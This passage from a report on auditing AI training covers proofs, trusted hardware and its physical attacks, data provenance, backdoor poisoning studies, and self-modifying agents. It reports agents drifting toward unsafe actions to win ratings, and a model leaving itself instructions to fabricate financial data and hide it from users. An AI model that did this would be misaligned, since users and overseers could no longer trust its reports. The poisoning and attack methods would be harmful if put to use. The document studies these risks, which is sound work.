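The proofs come from a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a proof that it ran correctly. The trainer's ordinary processors repeat the training outside the virtual machine and pass it the results. The program checks these results against the published hashes and recalculates only the entries that the auditor chose. It reads the specification as a secret input, so the same public program can check any model without revealing the architecture.

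The virtual machine also checks floating-point arithmetic directly. A computer stores 3 as 1.5 × 2¹ and 5 as 1.25 × 2². To check their product, the program multiplies 1.5 by 1.25 and adds the exponents, which gives 1.875 × 2³, or 15. It stores these parts as whole numbers and checks that the processor followed the rounding rules. Each pair of one multiplication and one addition takes about 90 equations, so a single entry that sums 16,384 products takes about 1.5 million.

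Doing this for every entry would be far too slow, so the auditor samples 4,605 from each set of values. If the trainer falsified at least 1% of the entries, the chance of missing all of them is about 1 in 100 billion billion. The auditor is much less likely to catch a trainer who falsified only a few entries. A set of values in the 405-billion-parameter example can have more than 33 million entries, and if the trainer altered 100 of them, the auditor would have only about a 1.4% chance of sampling one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that their security argument gives no formal guarantee when less than 1% of the entries are changed.

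### The estimates, and what they leave out

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the trainer's overhead would be about 2–10% for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and a training budget of $100 million. They think a proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months. No complete system exists, so nobody has measured the overhead in one.

The part of the estimate with the best evidence is the training time added by repeatable arithmetic. In measurements on a model with 7 billion parameters and eight Nvidia H100 processors, the increase was 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% with texts of 8,192. Hashing is expected to add 0.5–1.5% with an optimised program, while a simpler version adds 1.6–3.3%. Large runs also tend to split individual layers among the processors in a machine, which then have to exchange data. Repeatable settings for that exchange lose 64–89% of the bandwidth,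 and the estimate assumes that someone will write a faster replacement.

Proving one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 processors and cost an extra $14,000 or so, while checking a single operation would cost about $12. The proposed mix of 10,000 single operations, 600 checks of one or more layers and ten complete steps would cost $326,000 in total.

If the trainer tampered with 1% of the steps in a run of 100,000, ten complete proofs would have only about a 10% chance of including a tampered step. The smaller checks would improve these odds somewhat, but each covers only a small part of a step. Using 500 complete proofs would raise the chance to over 99% and the cost to about $7 million.

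Some claims can be verified with far fewer checks. If a trainer secretly used twice as much data as it declared, about half of the training inputs would be missing from the committed dataset, so seven random checks would detect this 99% of the time. The traffic record would also show extra training steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a limit on total computation would cost only $15,000 to $25,000.

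They contrast their estimate with one from 2025 by Baker and colleagues, who put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times the cost of training. Their estimate is lower mainly because the auditor checks only a sample of the steps, and a sample of the entries within each step. At the proposal's own prices, proving all 100,000 steps would cost about $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget, even if the auditor still sampled the entries. Proving every entry of every step would cost about 3 million times the budget. The proposal is therefore an improved spot check. The auditor doesn't have to repeat anything or see the data, but a trainer who tampers with one step will probably go undetected, as with replay.

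Thirteen problems remain open. The riskiest is the backward pass, because no one has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. Hardware faults are another problem, because a run of this size might include 100 to 1,000 random computing errors, and a dishonest trainer could pass off tampering as one of them. Cryptographers are also looking for proofs that tolerate rounding, as in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026). Such proofs might make it unnecessary to sample entries.

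The design covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It does not yet cover three common cases:

- **Mixture-of-experts models** send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. The computation then depends on the data, so the record must also include these choices.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains a model on its own completions, so the proof would have to cover how the model generated them.
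- **Training across several data centres** uses connections that different parties control, and the auditor would need a trustworthy record from each.

The last problem would be especially hard to solve for open training runs over the internet, because volunteers come and go and an auditor can hardly install a device at every volunteer's premises.

### How trusted hardware vouches for a run

AFTUNE, the audit system described earlier, uses a trusted execution environment to replay small parts of a run. A provider can also do all the training inside such environments, so nobody has to repeat it.

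*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a current version of trusted hardware that uses Intel and Nvidia processors. The Intel processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the provider's software never receives. When the program starts, the processor hashes the software it loads and signs the hash. Anyone can trace the signature back to the manufacturer through a chain of certificates. The graphics processors sign similar reports about their own firmware and settings. These reports are based on an identity that Nvidia builds into the chip, according to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026).

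These signed statements are called attestations. The client checks them, confirms that the hash matches the agreed program's, and only then sends the key that decrypts the training data. When training ends, the program can sign hashes of the data and the finished model, which ties both to the agreed code. The processors also encrypt every message between chips and add a tag that reveals any alteration.

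If the hardware works as intended, attestation covers every training step, so the client does not have to rely on a random check happening to select a faulty one. Attestation identifies the program but does not show that the program is free of flaws the provider could exploit.

### How much encryption slows training

Early results for training across several graphics processors were discouraging. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that protected training on four processors took 8.7 times as long on average as unprotected training. GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019, took 41.6 times as long.

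Most of the delay came from the number of messages. When n processors average their gradients by passing pieces around a ring, each encrypts or decrypts 4(n − 1) times, so four processors need 12 operations each. GPT-2-XL sent its gradients in 142 batches per step, so each processor performed 1,704 operations per step. Sending fewer, larger batches reduced the slowdown to about threefold. Nvidia had not yet released the software for protected training on several processors, so Lee and colleagues imitated the encryption with their own program, and their figures are now mainly of historical interest.

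Asad and Grunseid tested eight of Nvidia's newer B200 processors, which encrypt the links between them. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine:

| Model and number format | Unprotected | Protected | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Dense, 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
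| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

Encrypted communication between the processors accounted for the whole slowdown. This approach already adds less overhead than many of the replay methods, and it works with mixture-of-experts models. But Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the hardware was secure.

They did not test training across several machines, which is likely to be slower because a network card can't read a graphics processor's memory directly in protected mode. Data has to pass through the main processor on an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes per second. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo should suffer less from this, because their machines rarely exchange updates. Many volunteers couldn't take part, since this kind of attestation requires data-centre processors rather than consumer graphics cards.

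### Attacks by the owner of the machine

TEE.fail, an attack researchers published in October 2025, undermines the assumption that owners can't get at the keys. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* page explains that trusted execution environments are meant to protect a program even from attackers with extensive control over the machine. The researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000.

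The attack works because the memory encryption is deterministic, so writing the same value to the same place produces the same encrypted text. Suppose a program writes one of two values depending on each bit of a secret key. The attacker can't read the values but sees the encrypted texts repeat in a pattern such as A, B, A, A, which can reveal the key.

The researchers extracted cryptographic keys from Intel and AMD systems, including, in some cases, the secret attestation keys of fully updated, trusted machines. With stolen attestation keys, an attacker can also defeat Nvidia's protection and run AI jobs outside it. A dishonest provider could then claim that the agreed program was running in a protected environment while training the model in some other way. For verification, this is worse than a leak of the training data, which would harm the client's privacy but leave the record of the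 run intact.

SecurityWeek notes that the attack requires physical access to the machine. A client might reasonably trust a large cloud company not to open its own servers. In decentralised training, however, the machines belong to people the client doesn't trust, and $1,000 is little compared with the price of the hardware. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue mitigations. Designs for attesting AI models often exclude such attacks. *PAL\*M* (2026), for example, uses attestation to prove properties of large models, but it treats physical attacks as out of scope and relies on other defences against timing and similar side channels.

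Software attacks are also a concern. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that uses a technique called Rowhammer to flip bits in a graphics processor's memory. The attacker can use these errors to take control of the processor and then the host computer. The researchers demonstrated the full attack on one graphics processor and used simulated bit flips on others. This does not show that the protected mode can be broken in the same way, but it is a reason to test that mode independently.

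Even without an attack, the client depends on the manufacturers, which design the chips, control the keys at the top of the certificate chain and decide which flaws to fix. A manufacturer that made a mistake or acted under government pressure could vouch for a machine that isn't secure. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard this dependence on a few companies as a liability for international agreements, and they estimate that chips designed specifically for verification would take six to ten years to develop. Their own proposal still partly depends on trusted hardware, because it uses network cards that sign their own records. The team also suggests using protected graphics processors to record the traffic inside each machine.

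### Proofs and trusted hardware compared

| | Proof of every step | Sampled proofs, as proposed in June 2026 | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the client has to trust | The cryptography and the checking program | The cryptography, the checking program and the traffic record | The manufacturers, the agreed program and whoever has access to the machine |
| What the verifier learns | The training procedure, but not the data or parameters | Hashes, the number of layers and the approximate size of the model | The identity of the program and the state of the hardware |
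| Cost | About 250 seconds per fine-tuning step at 13 billion parameters | Estimated at 2–10% for the trainer, and at least $326,000 for the suggested general checks on a $100 million run | 11–13% more time on eight processors with the better settings, and 24% with 8-bit numbers |
| Largest demonstrated training job | One fine-tuning step of a 13-billion-parameter model | None | Speed tests on a model with about 43 billion parameters, on one machine |

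## How can training data and model files be traced?

A proof of training links a committed dataset to the finished weights. It does not establish where the dataset came from, or whether the file a client downloads a year later is the one the run produced. Provenance records are meant to cover both gaps. They consist mostly of hashes and signatures, so they need far less computation than replay or proofs, but they establish less.

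### Signatures from dataset to release

Suppose a law firm hires a provider to fine-tune an open model on 50,000 contracts. The firm then offers the result to others through a hub, a website that stores and distributes models. At each stage, whoever is responsible hashes the material and signs the hash:

| Stage | What the signature covers | What a failed check would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | A manifest with each file's hash, source and licence | Someone added, removed or changed a contract |
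| Code | The exact version of the training program | The provider used another version |
| Configuration | The step size, batch size, seed and starting model | Someone changed a setting |
| Container | A package of the program and all the software it needs | Someone replaced a software library |
| Checkpoints | Parameters and optimizer state at numbered steps | Someone swapped a checkpoint after signing |
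| Final weights | The files that users download | Someone altered the model after release |

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key signed a particular hash. To link the key to a person or company, the verifier needs a certificate from an organisation it trusts. Sigstore, a signing service for software, issues such certificates and records them in a public log. If an impostor obtained a certificate in the law firm's name, the firm could find it in the log.

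The Model Signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) signs model files. If the hub hosting a model changes a single weight, the file's hash no longer matches the signed one. Users also have to check that the signature belongs to the model they asked for, because a dishonest hub could deliver another of the same firm's models with its own valid signature.

A build attestation records how the weights were produced, which a signature on the weights alone does not. It is a signed statement that lists the hash of an output, the hashes of its inputs and the process that produced the output from them. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project, provides a format for such statements and graded advice on protecting the process.

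In the example, the provider's attestation records that weights W came from dataset D, and the firm's attestation records that D came from the raw contracts R through a cleaning script. A verifier can follow the hashes from W to D to R. If someone replaced the dataset after the cleaning, an honest provider's attestation would list a hash that doesn't match the one in the firm's. A related framework, in-toto, lets the owner specify in advance who may carry out each step and in what order, so a verifier can also detect a missing step.

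*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) reported in early 2025 that software vendors were increasingly adopting SLSA, which had also begun to be used in some fine-tuning. It described Model Signing as one component that must be combined with other tools to track a model's history.

### Who signs the statement?

The provider could train on another dataset and still sign a statement that names D, and the signature would be valid. The signature shows who vouched for the statement, which helps the law firm hold the provider responsible if someone discovers the statement is false, but it does not show that the stated computation produced the weights.

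Atlas, a framework from Intel Labs, uses trusted execution environments so that verifiers can rely less on the provider's word. Software in the provider's system produces an authenticated record whenever a pipeline turns one file into another. A separate transparency service stores these records and the expected hashes, and verifiers compare them with what they expected to happen. Spoczynski and colleagues tested a prototype on two fine-tuning jobs, one with the language model BERT and one with a model that ranks search results.

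Atlas's threat model includes dishonest providers, hubs and producers of data or models, even if they work together. It assumes that the hardware, the transparency service and the verifiers can be trusted, and it excludes physical attacks. A provider who extracted the processor's keys, as in TEE.fail, could therefore forge the records. Even an accurate record identifies only which files were used in training. If the dataset already contained a poisoned document when the firm signed the manifest, later checks will confirm that the dataset is unchanged without revealing the poisoning.

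### Testing whether a model trained on the stated data

A verifier can also look for traces of the data in the checkpoints. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), the trainer hands over the training data, the code and the checkpoints, and the verifier tests whether they belong together. The main test relies on the fact that a language model briefly does better on text it has just trained on. For an example d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

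M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on d)

Suppose the two losses are 3.12 and 3.11 before a stretch of training, so M is 0.01, and 3.10 and 3.02 afterwards, so M is 0.08. Such a jump in M, averaged over many examples, suggests that the model trained on them during that stretch. If the trainer invented the checkpoint, M should not jump.

The main experiments used GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorisation of a text peaked at the first checkpoint after the model had seen it, then slowly faded. The effect was clearer in larger models, up to 1 billion parameters, but weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the model less. Testing 1% of the examples was enough, and took about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any replay.

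This test catches the straight-line forgery described earlier, because the checkpoints on the line show no fresh memorization of the data. It also helps against a trainer who joins the start of one run to the end of another to hide what the second run had learned before, because the model's memorization of the earlier text suddenly disappears at the join.

The verifier can also estimate how much of the declared data the trainer skipped. It first measures the jump in memorisation for held-out examples and finds the level below which the lowest 10% fall. If the model really trained on a stretch of data, only a few of that stretch's examples, perhaps 1%, should fall below that level. If the trainer skipped half of them, the share would be about 5.5%, because the skipped half behaves like held-out text. Dividing 5.5% by 10% gives 0.55, an upper estimate of the fraction skipped. In the GPT-2 tests,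 this estimate distinguished complete training from runs that had skipped as little as 5% of a stretch. Because the estimate can be too high, Choi and colleagues use it to decide which stretches to replay.

### Proving that nothing else went in

The memorisation test can't detect text the trainer never declared, because the verifier doesn't know what to test. When Choi and colleagues secretly added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% program code to one 1,000-step stretch of training, the test did not detect the addition. But the parameters had moved unusually far during that stretch, and replay confirmed that the declared data could not explain the result.

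A careful trainer could avoid this by dropping some declared examples to make room for the secret ones, which hides the unusual movement. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few stretches would escape all their tests, and that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. Liu and Sharma make the same objection and designed Training Witnesses to verify both the inclusion and the exclusion of data.

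Inclusion is much easier to prove. A Merkle path shows that a document is on the committed list. If the tree stores the hashes in sorted order, the trainer can also prove that a document is absent from the list. For a document with hash 50, the trainer reveals two neighbouring entries, 47 and 53, which shows that 50 is not on the list. This proof covers only the exact text, because changing a comma changes the hash. It also doesn't rule out that the trainer used a document that was never on the list. To rule that out, the verifier has to account for the input to every training step.

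### Why 250 documents matter

A record of training data with small gaps could be good enough for a model trained on billions of documents if an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of them, as earlier studies assumed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption.

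The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They also varied the amount of clean text and trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

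Using 250 poisoned documents planted the backdoor at every model size tested, while 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. That model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests containing a trigger gave a similar result. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

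The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That would be less than 0.1% of the text in a single 1,000-step stretch of the GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues tested. The smallest addition in their experiments was 5%.

Random replay is more likely to catch poisoned data that is spread over many steps. If 250 different steps each contained one undeclared document, replaying 1% of steps would include at least one of them 92% of the time. An attacker could put the documents into fewer steps, but may then need more of them. In a separate experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when batches contained a higher share of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of updates on poisoned data, but they did not establish how many.

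Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and more complicated backdoors may need more examples. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The study did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models go through.

### Poison spread over several stages

After initial training, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers and then give it preference training on pairs of answers with one marked as better. The data for the two stages may come from different suppliers. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the data for both stages to make models obey harmful requests that included a trigger phrase.

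In the first stage, they poisoned some of the 4,500 examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests. In the second, they swapped the better and worse answers in some of the pairs. For preference training with DPO, a method that learns directly from the pairs, the results on a model with 1.7 billion parameters were:

| Poisoned refusal examples | Poisoned preference pairs | Harmful requests obeyed after the trigger |
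|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The first row is the most worrying for an auditor. Before preference training, poisoning 2% of the refusal examples (about 90) made the model obey over 90% of triggered requests. Clean preference training then seemed to remove the backdoor. But poisoning only 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22) still helped a second attack succeed, so some trace of the first attack had evidently remained.

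With PPO, which first trains a separate model to score answers, neither attack achieved much alone. Combining them worked on larger models but not on the smallest one.

With DPO, poisoned preference pairs alone were enough to reach 92.8%, so Sanderson and colleagues go too far in concluding that each attacker looks negligible when tested alone. They also add 0.5% and 1% to get a total budget of 1.5%, although the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. Still, a client who approves each supplier's data separately could miss the combination. Once someone discovers the poison, a chain of attestations would show which later models inherited it.

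### Unaltered data in a harmful order

Even with a complete and clean dataset, the trainer can change the resulting model by choosing the order of the examples. Suppose a model has a single parameter that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example. If the examples are 1, 1, 3 and 3, in that order, the parameter ends at about 2.44. If the order is 3, 3, 1 and 1, it ends at about 1.31, because later examples count for more.

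Choi and colleagues cite a reordering attack from *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2021). The trainer uses the current parameters to arrange genuine examples so that the next updates move the model in a direction the trainer chooses. A manifest that lists the right files would not reveal the reordering. A Merkle root published before training fixes the order, but the trainer may have already chosen a harmful order.

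Choi and colleagues compute the random seed from the dataset. The trainer hashes each example, then hashes those hashes together with a 32-bit number it chooses. A public program turns the result into the starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document changes the whole order unpredictably, so the trainer can't design documents for a particular point in the run.

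The trainer's own number lets it repeat an experiment with different seeds, but also gives it about 4 billion attempts at finding an order it prefers. For example, a random order puts four particular documents in the last 1% of the run about once in 100 million tries, and each try requires only a new shuffle, not a new training run. The joint coin toss described at the start of this report would remove the trainer's choice of seed. The memorisation test also shows only whether the model saw an example in the right stretch of training, so detecting a changed order within a stretch would require replay.

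### Proofs that include the data policy

Zero-knowledge proofs can combine these requirements. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, describe a system that proves both that each fine-tuning step was correct and that its data followed a published policy. It works as follows:

1. The trainer builds a Merkle tree in which each leaf covers one example with its source, licence and preprocessing.
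2. It publishes the root and the hash of a policy manifest, which lists the permitted licences, the training settings and limits for each category of data.
3. At each step, it either draws the batch from a public seed or keeps the selection secret and proves that every example belongs to the tree.
4. It proves that the update followed the manifest, and the system combines the step proofs into one.

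Each limit is checked against a running total. For example, a policy might allow 600 medical examples per pass through the data. If the first three batches contain 2, 0 and 1, the running total is 3. The final proof shows, without revealing which examples the trainer used, that no total exceeded its limit.

Every batch must come from the committed tree, so a valid proof rules out undeclared additions during fine-tuning, which sampled replay can't do. However, the proof relies on the labels. If the trainer marks a medical record as general text, the count will be wrong but the proof will still be valid.

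Like VeriLoRA, the system uses LoRA. Akgül and colleagues report that, for texts of 2,048 tokens, proving a step took 16.8 seconds with the smaller of two main settings and 31.2 seconds with the larger. The final proof was 4.1 MB, and a laptop checked it in 181 milliseconds. Keeping the selection secret added 6.4% to the proving time. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 2–3% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

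These figures need independent confirmation. The paper does not name the base model or give its size, so the proving times are hard to compare with VeriLoRA's. It describes passes of 10,000 steps, but 200,000 examples in batches of 64 would take only 3,125 steps. The listed limits add up to 15,600 examples per pass, far fewer than either step count would use, so it is unclear what the report of no violations covers.

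### Private data held by many participants

In federated learning, no one can compile a single manifest, because the records have to stay with the participants. If the participants are hospitals, each could commit to its own records and publish only the root hash. But then nobody could check whether two hospitals had treated the same patient, whose record may count twice. Comparing plain hashes would reveal the duplicate, but adding random strings before hashing, to stop outsiders from guessing who was a patient, would hide it.

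Akgül and colleagues simulated a distributed training network with up to 200 participants. Each participant committed to its data and provided proofs for some of its training steps, while a central manifest set limits for the whole group. When auditors verified 10% of the participants' steps, they had a more than 99% chance of detecting an altered step size or forbidden data within two rounds.

The audit compares the training with what each participant declared, so it can't verify that the declared records are genuine. A hospital could invent 250 patient files, label them correctly under the policy and commit to them before training. Every proof would then be valid, and privacy rules would prevent anyone from reading the files.

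Signatures from the original source could help trace training data. C2PA, a media standard first adopted in photography and journalism, attaches signed statements about where an image came from and how it was edited. A medical scanner could sign its images in a similar way. A hospital would then need access to a scanner's key to forge scans, but it could still choose which genuine ones to leave out.

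## Can a learning procedure that changes itself be audited?

Replay, proofs and provenance records all check a run against a procedure the parties agreed on beforehand. In Su and colleagues' OVIG, for example, the published task fixes the whole training path, so verifiers can work out before training starts how to replay any stretch of it. But some systems revise their procedure as they run. A meta-learned system may adjust its own update rule, and an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) may rewrite the notes and programs that guide its later work. An auditor then has to check the changes to the procedure as well as the training.

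No one seems to have published a scheme that checks both for a whole run. The extended notation and the three-step example that follow are inferences from existing schemes, not published results.

### A rule with its own state

In ordinary training, the rule f is fixed. When the rule can change, f also depends on a rule state φ, which might be a step size, the weights of a learned optimizer or an agent's written instructions. A second function, g, updates φ:

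(θ′, s′) = f(θ, s, d; φ)

φ′ = g(φ, history)

The history is whatever g draws on, such as past losses, test scores or users' ratings.

Suppose the model is a single number θ that starts at 0, with no optimizer state, and f moves θ a fraction φ of the way towards the current example. The parties agree that φ starts at 0.5 and that g halves it after every step. The provider follows g after step 1, but after step 2 it sets φ to 1 instead of 0.125.

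| Step | Example | Agreed φ | Result with agreed φ | Recorded φ | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.125 | 6 | 1 | 13 |

A verifier who replays step 3 with the recorded φ gets 5 + 1 × (13 − 5) = 13, which matches the record. The verifier also finds nothing wrong in steps 1 and 2, because every update followed the rule in force at the time. Yet the last example has completely overwritten the model. The verifier can only notice this by knowing that g halves φ, so 0.25 should have become 0.125.

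The provider also has to commit to φ at every step. Otherwise, it could choose φ afterwards to justify almost any result, such as explaining a 9 at step 3 by claiming that φ was 0.5. A single step size can't account for arbitrary changes to billions of parameters, but a learned rule with many parameters of its own could account for a much wider range of changes.

### When a verifier can replay the changes

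One solution is to treat φ as part of the optimizer state and g as part of f. The combined rule then stays fixed even though φ changes, so ordinary replay can check it. Step-size schedules already work roughly this way. Akgül and colleagues include the step size and the schedule's identity in the hash chain that links their training steps. Liu and Sharma say that Training Witnesses works for any closed update function, meaning one that depends only on its declared inputs. Their software extracts and replays the compiled training program, which keeps no hidden state between steps. A self-adjusting rule should count as closed if φ is a declared input.

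For this to work, g itself must be fixed, its inputs must be recorded, and the verifier must be able to run it again. These conditions are often hard to meet. If g uses customers' ratings, a log shows which ratings the provider recorded, but not whether real customers gave them. If g asks a language model to propose a new rule, the verifier needs the same model, prompt and random seed, and arithmetic that is repeatable. If an engineer chooses the new rule, nobody can replay the decision, and the best available evidence is a signed record of who approved it.

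Random sampling also works poorly for rule changes. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and 20 rule changes, one of them unauthorised. A verifier who examines a random 1% of steps, and checks g only at those steps, has about a 1% chance of finding the unauthorised change. Checking all 20 changes would find it for certain, and this takes very little computation if g only halves a number. But if g trains 50 candidate rules for 1,000 steps each and keeps the best, repeating the 20 changes takes a million steps, ten times as many as the run itself.

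### Search, self-made data and agents

MAML's outer loop changes the starting point but not the update rule f, which does change in a system that keeps meta-training its optimizer during a run. In such a system, the history consists of losses on practice tasks, and a verifier who has the tasks and seeds can recompute those losses.

In an automated search over architectures and settings, φ is the current design and g compares the scores of possible replacements. The record has to include the losing candidates, since a provider could otherwise leave out a better one and claim that its preferred design scored best. If the architecture changes in the middle of a run, the verifier also needs to know how the old parameters carried over into the new model.

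When a model writes its own training data, the trainer can't publish a Merkle root of the dataset in advance, because the dataset doesn't exist yet. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) describes one such system, Absolute-Zero, in which a single model alternates between inventing coding tasks and solving them. The trainer could commit to the prompts, the seeds and the filter that selects examples, and then to each batch as it is produced. A verifier could regenerate any batch if the arithmetic is repeatable. If the arithmetic isn't repeatable, the trainer could produce many batches and keep the ones it preferred, as contributors can in decentralised reinforcement learning.

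An agent can greatly change its behaviour without any training by editing its memory, its tools or its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). These edits don't change the hash of the model's parameters.

### Misevolution

Shao and colleagues use the word misevolution for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself, even if nobody attacks it. They tested four pathways, through the model, memory, tools and workflow. In the extended notation, the model's parameters are θ, and the other three belong to φ.

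Every model tested scored lower on safety after training on self-generated data. The decline was gradual in a 200-step run of Absolute-Zero, measured every ten steps. A computer-use agent that chose its own exercises stopped refusing some harmful requests and no longer avoided phishing websites. Safety declined even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so an auditor could read every training example and find nothing to object to. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

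**Memory.** A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of software problems and wrote summaries of its strategies. With these summaries in its context and its parameters unchanged, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The share of requests that produced such code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In another memory test, seven models received records of earlier conversations and the ratings that followed. In more than 60% of cases, several of the leading models then chose actions that had earned good ratings but harmed the user or the business. One model told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the records, none of the models did anything unsafe. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the test measures how easily misleading experience can sway a model, but not how often an agent in real use would gather such experience.

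They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service. The agent behaved well until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. A safety test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

**Tools.** Each of 25 cases had two tasks. The first was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one that unpacks archive files. The second called for a similar tool in a risky situation, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a path leading outside the intended folder. On average, the eight models acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. Only the worst model reached 76%, although the paper's introduction gives a figure of over 76%.

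The researchers also made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of requests to turn a sample into a tool. An instruction to assess each project's safety beforehand raised that rate to 69%.

AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, spent 20 rounds improving an agent's results on coding problems. In the winning workflow, the agent wrote three answers and then combined them into one. The agent's refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final step tended to select detailed answers, and in one case it selected working code for contacting an attacker's server over a version that only printed messages. The workflow looked innocuous, so an auditor who read it would probably not have been alarmed.

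### Later tests with newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, ran similar memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. Some of the same researchers worked on both papers, so this is not an independent replication. Averaged over the 11 models, the shares of unsafe responses in the 40 memory cases were:

| Setting | Without memory | With memory | With memory and a safety reminder |
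|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Memory can't explain all of the unsafe behaviour in sales, since nearly half of the responses were unsafe without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe response in any setting, while each of the other ten models responded unsafely in at least 90% of the service cases once it had a memory. Another language model judged the responses, and each setting had only about ten cases.

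In the tool tests, the models reused their own tools unsafely in 24–56% of cases and adopted malicious code from outside in 82–95%. A safety reminder reduced Gemini 3 Pro's rate of adopting malicious code from 95% to under 3%, but Seed-OSS-36B's rate stayed at 89%. A client therefore can't assume a reminder that works for one model will work for another.

One experiment found the opposite of misevolution. Liu and colleagues let agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Some agents rewrote the file that holds their core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. All four models resisted at least as well as before. Successful attacks on Qwen3-32B fell from 53% to 33%, but two other models each resisted only one more attack than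 before. About a third of the network's most popular posts discussed safety, and the agents may have picked up their caution from them.

These agents would be hard to audit even when they become safer, because they stored what they had learned in their context, new notes, log files, Python code, skill files and the core instructions. A commitment to φ would have to cover all of these, since an agent could keep an important instruction in any file the auditor left out.

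### Telling drift from tampering

In the refund example, the agent saved the conversation and its rating, as its designers intended. Every change to φ followed g, and the harm came from what g rewards. If the provider had secretly inserted a false conversation into the memory file, φ′ would no longer equal g(φ, history), and a verifier with the committed history could detect the mismatch. Commitments can expose tampering with the rule, but not drift that results from following it. Safety tests can catch drift if they cover the behaviour that has changed, though they can miss a hidden backdoor.

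A customer could cause the same collapse on purpose by demanding an unreasonable refund and then giving a high rating. The attack enters through the history, and g processes it correctly, so the record looks like ordinary drift. Shao and colleagues' test with malicious software projects is similar. They count the result as misevolution, but someone has to plant the malicious code first.

OpenAI has disclosed cases in which models wrote instructions that affected their own later behaviour. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI published six accounts of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September 2026, including one of models inserting instructions for future versions of themselves. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes a case in which a model left itself instructions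 to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI said that models often followed instructions to hide mistakes, but that the six reports describe individual cases and do not indicate how common such behaviour is. An auditor could find notes like these by reading a complete log, but a log of hashes alone would not reveal their contents.

### Keeping the judge out of reach

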